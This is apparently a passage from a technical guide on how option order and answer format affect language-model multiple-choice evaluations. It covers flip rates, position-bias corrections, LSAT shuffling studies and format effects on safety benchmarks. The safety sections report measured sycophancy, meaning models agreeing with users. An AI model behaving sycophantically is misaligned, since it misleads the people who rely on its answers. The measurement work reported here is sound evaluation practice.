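| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 points | 2.9 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 points | 2.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 points | 3.4 points |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 points | 1.5 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 points | 3.6 points |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have much less position bias. The results for direct answers support this only weakly, because Qwen3-235B had a larger gap than every other model except the smallest. The trend is more regular with step-by-step reasoning, which reduced the gap in six of the eight models. Worked examples could make the bias much worse. With five examples and direct answers, Qwen3-1.7B's gap rose to 56.9 points.

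The study doesn't divide questions by difficulty or adjust the gaps for accuracy. Reasoning often raises scores, so some of the improvement may be the usual narrowing of gaps near the ceiling. Hanna and Feng's results for GPT-4.1 mini on MMLU allow a rough check. Asking the model to reason first raised its accuracy from 81.8% to 89.1% and lowered its flip rate from 20.3% to about 13.1%. As a share of the cap, the flip rate went from 0.28 to 0.30, so the model flipped less only to the extent that it made fewer errors. Reasoning also raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 6.5 points, but its flip rate, as noted earlier, hardly changed.

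Li and colleagues also used translations of MMLU questions, which change how hard the text is for a model to understand but not the subject. Even with step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-30B's gap was 27.5 points in Japanese, compared with 3.4 in English. DeepSeek-V4's gap was at most 3.4 points in any language. GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese but no more than 6.0 in Arabic, Japanese and Spanish, so a general loss of ability outside English is unlikely to explain its gap in Chinese.

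Models had the smallest gaps in thinking mode, where they reason at length before answering. Li and colleagues describe models in this mode as nearly immune to position bias. DeepSeek-V3.2 clearly improved in thinking mode, but DeepSeek-V4's gap was already so small that it had little room to improve. Gaps in accuracy also don't measure how many individual answers changed.

### Shuffling the LSAT

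The clearest null result comes from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools, on which the strongest models make almost no errors. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on LSAT questions, which have five options each. Shuffling the options once on 1,037 questions from ten older tests made no significant difference to any model's accuracy.

The table below shows how many questions changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Each of these questions was answered wrong in one of the two orders, so the share of questions that changed can't exceed the sum of the two error rates.

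| Model | Original | Shuffled | Results that changed | Largest possible | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.7% | 0.5% | 2.4% | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 97.4% | 2.4% | 4.9% | 0.49 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2% | 97.0% | 3.1% | 5.8% | 0.53 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.2% | 6.2% | 13.6% | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.5% | 29.7% | 85.8% | 0.35 |

Ku contrasts the large models, whose results changed on 0.5% to 6.2% of questions, with the two small ones, whose results changed on 25% to 30%. The contrast disappears after adjusting for the number of errors. As a share of the most changes possible given each model's errors, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 Thinking and QwQ-32B had more changes than the 7-billion-parameter model. These shares are uncertain for most of the large models because only a few dozen of their results changed, but they give no sign that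 the large models were more stable relative to their number of errors.

Ku also argues that the small models were answering partly at random, not responding to position, because about as many results improved as got worse. But a random shuffle would produce that balance even in a model that always answered A. Ku's repeated runs are better evidence. The 7-billion-parameter model gave the same answer all five times on only 35% of questions, compared with 93% for GPT-5, so ordinary variation between runs could explain many of the smaller model's changes. Ku also found no significant unevenness in how often the models chose each letter, which makes a strong letter preference unlikely.

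The result rules out a large loss of accuracy from this shuffle on questions like these. For GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, equivalence tests excluded a difference of 2 points or more, both overall and in each section of the test. A moderate disturbance that would matter on harder questions could still have gone undetected, because subtracting 0.5 from the log-odds of a model at 98.8% lowers its accuracy by only about 0.8 points, well within the 2-point margin.

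A single shuffle also misses many unstable items. On five-option questions, *Maya a1* found that two random orders revealed only 56% of the items that flipped in a full set of five orders, while four revealed 92%. The figures for the LSAT may differ, but more orders would have made the test stronger.

The null results are much weaker on the most recent official LSAT, which has just 77 questions. The other small model scored 53.2% in the original order and 64.9% after the shuffle, but this difference of nearly 12 points was not statistically significant. Its two scores on the larger set were almost identical, which suggests that the difference was due to chance, but the official test alone could not have shown that.

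### When probabilities are near 0 or 1

A model's answer probabilities can also reach a ceiling on questions that have no right answer. In *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, Kang (2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on pairs of yes-or-no judgements, many from old opinion polls. In a 1997 Gallup poll, 50% of people called Bill Clinton honest when asked about him first, and 57% did when asked about Al Gore first. But the share who gave different answers about the two politicians was almost the same in either order, at about 22%. This pattern, called the QQ equality, holds approximately across many human surveys, and Kang checked whether it also held for the model.

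Kang read the model's probability for each answer instead of counting many people's replies. Those probabilities contained little information because, in 17 of 18 pairs, most measured answers had a probability above 99% for one option. Asking the model to answer as a survey respondent barely helped, and 7 of 8 pairs still showed this pattern.

Five of the 18 pairs satisfied the equality, but for different reasons. In one pair, question order hardly changed the answers. In another, the probability of "yes" fell by 39 points on one question and rose by 39 on the other when each was asked second, and these changes cancelled out in the test. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that question order had no effect, or that the model answers as people do.

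An evaluator who sees probabilities near 100% in one format can't assume that the answer will stay the same in another. In one saturated pair, the probability of "yes" to the same question rose by 99 percentage points when it was asked second. This differs from reordering options, because the model's first answer stayed in the conversation and could affect the second.

Kang also tested 13 pairs with the answer letters A and B assigned in both orders, and the verdict changed on four. Kang recommends swapping the labels and checking how spread out the probabilities are before drawing conclusions from them. An evaluator who uses probabilities in a tiered test can do the same in each tier, since a tier where nearly every probability is close to 0 or 1 will hide small format effects even when accuracy is far from the ceiling.

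## Correcting for format effects and reporting them

An evaluator who finds that option order changes a model's answers can correct the answers, change the answer format or report the effect without correcting it. The simplest correction is to ask the model to ignore the order, but there is little evidence that this works. When Zheng and colleagues told GPT-3.5-turbo that the options were in random order and that it should consider them without bias, its RStd on MMLU rose from 5.5 to 6.1 points. RStd measures how much accuracy varies with the letter of the correct answer. More effective corrections adjust the model's letter probabilities or combine its answers from several orders.

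### Dividing out a letter preference

Zheng and colleagues' method, PriDe, assumes that a letter's probability is the product of two things, apart from rescaling:

probability of a letter ∝ prior for that letter × belief in the option at that letter.

The prior is how much the model favours the letter whatever option it holds. To estimate and remove it, the evaluator can:

1. Set aside about 5% of the items and ask them in all K rotations.
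2. For each of these items, take the geometric mean of each letter's probabilities over the rotations, and rescale the means to add up to 1. Every option appears once at every letter, so the beliefs contribute equally to each mean and cancel out, which leaves the prior.
3. Average the priors over the items.
4. On the remaining items, divide each letter's probability by its prior and choose the letter with the highest result.

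None of this requires the correct answers. Suppose a model's prior is twice as high for A as for any other letter:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed probability | 46% | 35% | 12% | 8% |
| Prior | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| After dividing and rescaling | 30% | 45% | 15% | 10% |

The answer changes from A to B. When Phi-3-mini got the radiator question wrong, the option at A was about 1.27 times as probable as "heat" at B or C, and about 2.13 times as probable as "heat" at D. Correcting for a prior that favoured A by more than these ratios would change all three wrong answers to "heat".

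PriDe uses one average prior for all items, but a model's preference may vary from item to item, so the model may still choose different options in different orders after the correction. In a tiered test, the evaluator should take the set-aside items from every tier and check whether the estimated prior differs between tiers.

### Combining several orders

To use the reversal product, an evaluator runs each question twice, once with the options in a given order and once with them reversed. The evaluator then multiplies each option's two probabilities and chooses the option with the largest product. For example, Phi-3-mini gave electrical 0.56 and heat 0.44 when the order was electrical, heat, light, solar. If it gave solar, now at A, 0.56 and heat 0.44 in the reverse order, heat's product would be 0.44 × 0.44, or 0.19. Electrical and solar would each have a high probability in one order and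 almost none in the other, so their products would be close to zero and heat would be chosen.

Reversing four options swaps A with D and B with C, so the method removes only the part of a letter preference that differs between those partners. Ok and colleagues describe this in terms of the amount a preference adds to the logarithm of each letter's score:

| Preference | A | B | C | D | What remains after averaging the two orders |
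|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady decline from A to D | +3 | +1 | −1 | −3 | Nothing |
| Outer letters over inner ones | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | All of it |
| A over all the others | +3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |

In the last row, the preference for A becomes a weaker preference for both A and D. Real preferences are mixtures, and on four-option tests about half of a typical preference remained, measured by its standard deviation.

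PriDe and the reversal product both need letter probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. A majority vote needs only the answers. The evaluator asks the question in several orders and takes the option that the model chose most often. Voting can end in a tie. On the radiator question, Phi-3-mini chose a different option in each order, so the vote is tied four ways. Averaging the probabilities instead would give heat, which came first or a strong second in every order. The tie-breaking rule must not depend on letters or positions, or it could bring back the bias that the vote is meant to remove.

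Hanna and Feng took a majority vote over all rotations with four models on two benchmarks. Voting raised accuracy in all eight cases, by 0.3 to 3.4 points over asking once in the original order. Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the most flips, had the largest gain. For GPT-4.1 mini on MMLU, voting took four times as many requests and added only 0.3 points, while reasoning before answering added 7.3 points with a single, longer reply.

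On 1,000 four-option items, PriDe takes about 1,150 prompts, the reversal product takes 2,000, and a vote over the rotations takes 4,000. Measuring the flip rate after a correction requires a corrected answer for every rotation, which raises the total to 4,000 prompts for PriDe and 8,000 for the reversal product.

### How the corrections compare

Ok and colleagues applied the corrections to the same stored answers from their open models, for tests with at least three answer options. The accuracy range is the gap between a model's highest and lowest accuracy as the letter of the correct answer varies. Rank reversals are the share of model pairs on a benchmark whose accuracy ranking changes between rotations. The table gives changes in flip rate and skew as geometric means.

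| Method | Change in flip rate | Change in positional skew | Accuracy range | Rank reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | | | 16.7 points | 15.4% |
| PriDe | 0% | −32% | 9.6 points | 15.4% |
| Reversal product | −42% | −24% | 8.2 points | 10.6% |
| PriDe, then reversal product | −42% | −37% | 5.3 points | 10.6% |

PriDe mainly changes which letters the unstable answers fall on, not how many answers are unstable. About 3.5% of items stopped flipping under PriDe and 2.7% started, compared with 15.9% and 0.9% under the reversal product. The accuracy range doesn't show this difference, because the two methods do about equally well on it. PriDe probably did not reduce rank reversals because two models can change places between rotations only if some answers change between right and wrong.

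The choice therefore depends on the problem. PriDe takes little computation and reduces the advantage a model gains when correct answers appear at a letter it favours. The reversal product is better for a leaderboard whose rankings depend on option order, although one pair of models in ten still changed places. Using both gave the narrowest accuracy range but no fewer rank reversals than the reversal product alone.

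### Why a stable answer can still be wrong

A correction that combines orders can make a model consistent by fixing its answer on a wrong option. Suppose 16 items flip. On ten of them the model is right in three of the four rotations. On the other six it is right in one rotation and picks the same wrong option in the other three. A majority vote gives:

| | Before the vote | After the vote |
|---|---|---|
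| Items that flip | 16 | 0 |
| Average number right | 9 | 10 |
| Items with the same wrong answer in every order | 0 | 6 |

The vote removes every flip, but accuracy rises by only one item in 16. Six items that the model sometimes answered correctly now look like consistent mistakes.

The reversal product had a similar effect. It raised average accuracy by 2.8 points, but the share of items on which the model chose the same wrong option in every rotation also rose, by 6.2 points. In nine out of ten of these cases, the model had already been choosing that option more often than any other. In 38% of them, it had previously switched between wrong options without ever choosing the right one, so not all of these cases involved losing a right answer.

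Anyone who uses agreement across orders as a sign of reliability should therefore measure it before the correction. A majority vote always has a flip rate of zero over the orders it combines, however consistent the model is. Hanna and Feng tested an even clearer case, in which the model answered without seeing the options and a program matched its text to the most similar option. Option order had no effect, but GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on MMLU fell from 81.8% to 46.7%, partly because the program could not match every reply.

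### When to correct and when to report the raw effect

A corrected score is appropriate for comparing models' knowledge, because option order shouldn't affect their ranking. To predict what users will experience, the evaluator should score the system they will use. A score from a four-way vote would be too high for a product that asks each question once, since its users get the uncorrected answer. If the product takes the vote, the voted score is the right one, and the report should account for the extra prompts.

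Some products always present options in the same order, such as a form that lists "no action needed" first. An average over rotations could hide a serious problem with this order, so the evaluator should report results for it separately. The evaluator should always report raw results beside corrected ones, because readers cannot work out the original flip rate from a corrected score.

Changing the answer format is a bigger step than correcting for letters because it can change the task. In Hanna and Feng's two-stage format, the model wrote an answer without seeing the options, then matched it to one. For GPT-4.1 mini on MMLU, this lowered the flip rate from 20.3% to 12.6% with almost no change in accuracy. For Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Challenge, it raised the flip rate from 30.0% to 36.3% and lowered accuracy by 7 points. A new format therefore needs its own measurements, and any score that replaces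 the old one should be labeled with the new format.

### Format effects in safety evaluations

*Safety Under Scaffolding*, first released in March 2026 and revised in October, examined whether a model's safety scores change when developers build it into a larger system. It tested six models on four benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, appropriate refusals and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that wrap a model in extra steps. The study scored 60,112 answers in total.

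Two of the scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than a point. The third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. Map-reduce splits a question into sub-questions, answers each in a separate call and combines the results in a final call. The final call included the original answer options, but at most 4% of the sub-question prompts did, so the scaffold had largely turned a multiple-choice test into an open-ended one partway through.

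This led to a smaller experiment on the answer format itself. Five models answered 220 matched questions both with lettered options and in their own words. The table gives the percentage of safe or correct answers:

| Benchmark | Questions | Lettered options | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 points |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 points |
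| BBQ (social bias) | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 points |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 points |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 points |

Models looked safer but less knowledgeable with open-ended questions. Differences in percentage points also look smaller when scores are near the ceiling. On BBQ, unsafe or wrong answers fell from 34 in 600 to 5 in 600, which multiplies the odds of a safe answer by about seven, though this estimate is very uncertain because only five failures remained. On sycophancy, the odds only slightly more than doubled, although the difference in percentage points was four times as large.

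The differences come from more than the answer format. A program read the lettered answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so a lenient judge would also make models look safer. A language model audited 30 open-ended BBQ answers and found no lenient judgements, but this is a small check. On the 28 BBQ questions where the passage gave a definite answer, models scored 99.3% open-ended and 91.1% with letters, which suggests they weren't scoring well just by declining to commit to an answer.

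The answer format changed several conclusions. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy best with lettered options, while Claude Opus 4.6 did best without them. The models' bias scores on BBQ were 6.7 points apart with lettered options but only 2.5 points apart with open-ended questions.

The explanation for the map-reduce result also changed. On 200 questions from TruthfulQA and BBQ, Claude Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 with map-reduce, and 186 with map-reduce when every call included the options. Restoring the options recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four of the five models tested, and none for Llama 4. The new prompts also told the models to consider the options, so restoring them may not account for the whole recovery.

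The scoring method also affected the results. Replacing the language-model judge with a program that searched for refusal keywords would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

### When a score feeds a safety decision

Suppose a company will release only models that resist sycophancy on at least 50% of questions. The threshold is invented, but the scores come from the format experiment:

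| Model | Lettered options | Open-ended | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% | Passes in both |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% | Passes only open-ended |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% | Passes only open-ended |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% | Fails in both |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% | 29.3% | Fails in both |

For two of the five models, the decision depends on the format. Neither score alone shows whether the model is sycophantic, though the disagreement doesn't make either score false. The company should decide before testing which format best matches how people will use the model, and give that format's result the most weight. If the formats disagree, it should read the answers to find out why. Until it knows, the cautious choice is to act on the less reassuring score.

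The less reassuring score is the lower one on a sycophancy test but the higher one on a test of dangerous knowledge, where a high score indicates that the model knows more. If format affected such a test as it affects MMLU, open-ended questions alone would make a model look less dangerous. *Safety Under Scaffolding* did not test dangerous capabilities or deception, so the size and direction of format effects in tests of either are still unknown.

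Averages over models or benchmarks are a poor basis for these decisions. The map-reduce scaffold changed average resistance to sycophancy by 0.4 points, but it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The study estimates the reliability of a combined safety score at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an interval from 0 to 0.88, and advises against using such a score to decide whether to release a model. It recommends reporting every safety benchmark in both formats and notes that neither the EU's AI Act nor the US guidance NIST AI 800-2 requires this.

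### A reporting template

A report needs one row per model, with enough detail for readers to recalculate the overall score for their own mix of questions. The row below is for an invented model and is shown as a column to fit the page. Each tier has 400 four-option items, and 95% intervals are in brackets.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, lettered options, average of four rotations | 98% (97–99) | 80% (77–83) | 50% (46–54) |
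| Accuracy, free response | 95% (93–97) | 70% (66–74) | 35% (30–40) |
| Difference, in points | 3 (1–5) | 10 (6–14) | 15 (11–19) |
| Flip rate | 4% (3–6) | 24% (20–28) | 50% (45–55) |
| Flip cap | 8% | 80% | 100% |
| Positional skew | 0.09 (from 16 items) | 0.06 (from 96 items) | 0.05 (from 200 items) |
| Repeat disagreement, same order twice | 1% | 5% | 12% |
| Disagreement between two different orders | 2% | 14% | 30% |
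| Tier weight | 60% | 30% | 10% |

The rest of the entry doesn't vary by tier:

- **Overall accuracy:** 87.8% (86.6–89.0) with lettered options and 81.5% (79.6–83.4) with free response, using the tier weights above.
- **Source of the weights:** a sample of 500 questions from the product's users.
- **Source of the difficulty labels:** the average success rate of 12 other models over both formats, with no tested model or close relative among them.
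- **Cuts between tiers:** success rates above 90%, from 65% to 85%, and from 35% to 60%, fixed before testing.
- **Correction for letter preference:** none.
- **Scoring:** the most probable letter in the reply's first position for lettered options, and answer matching for free response, with 50 replies per tier checked by hand.
- **Model version, settings and test dates:** stated in full, since a provider may change a model without changing its name.

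With equal weights, the same results would give 76.0% and 66.7%. The easy tier's 4% flip rate is half its cap, the same share as in the hard tier.

Random guessing among four options could explain the entire 15-point difference between formats in the hard tier, 7.5 of the 10 points in the medium tier and 1.25 of the 3 points in the easy tier. This row is therefore weak evidence that the options reveal answers, and fairly strong evidence that their order affects the model's choices on medium and hard questions.
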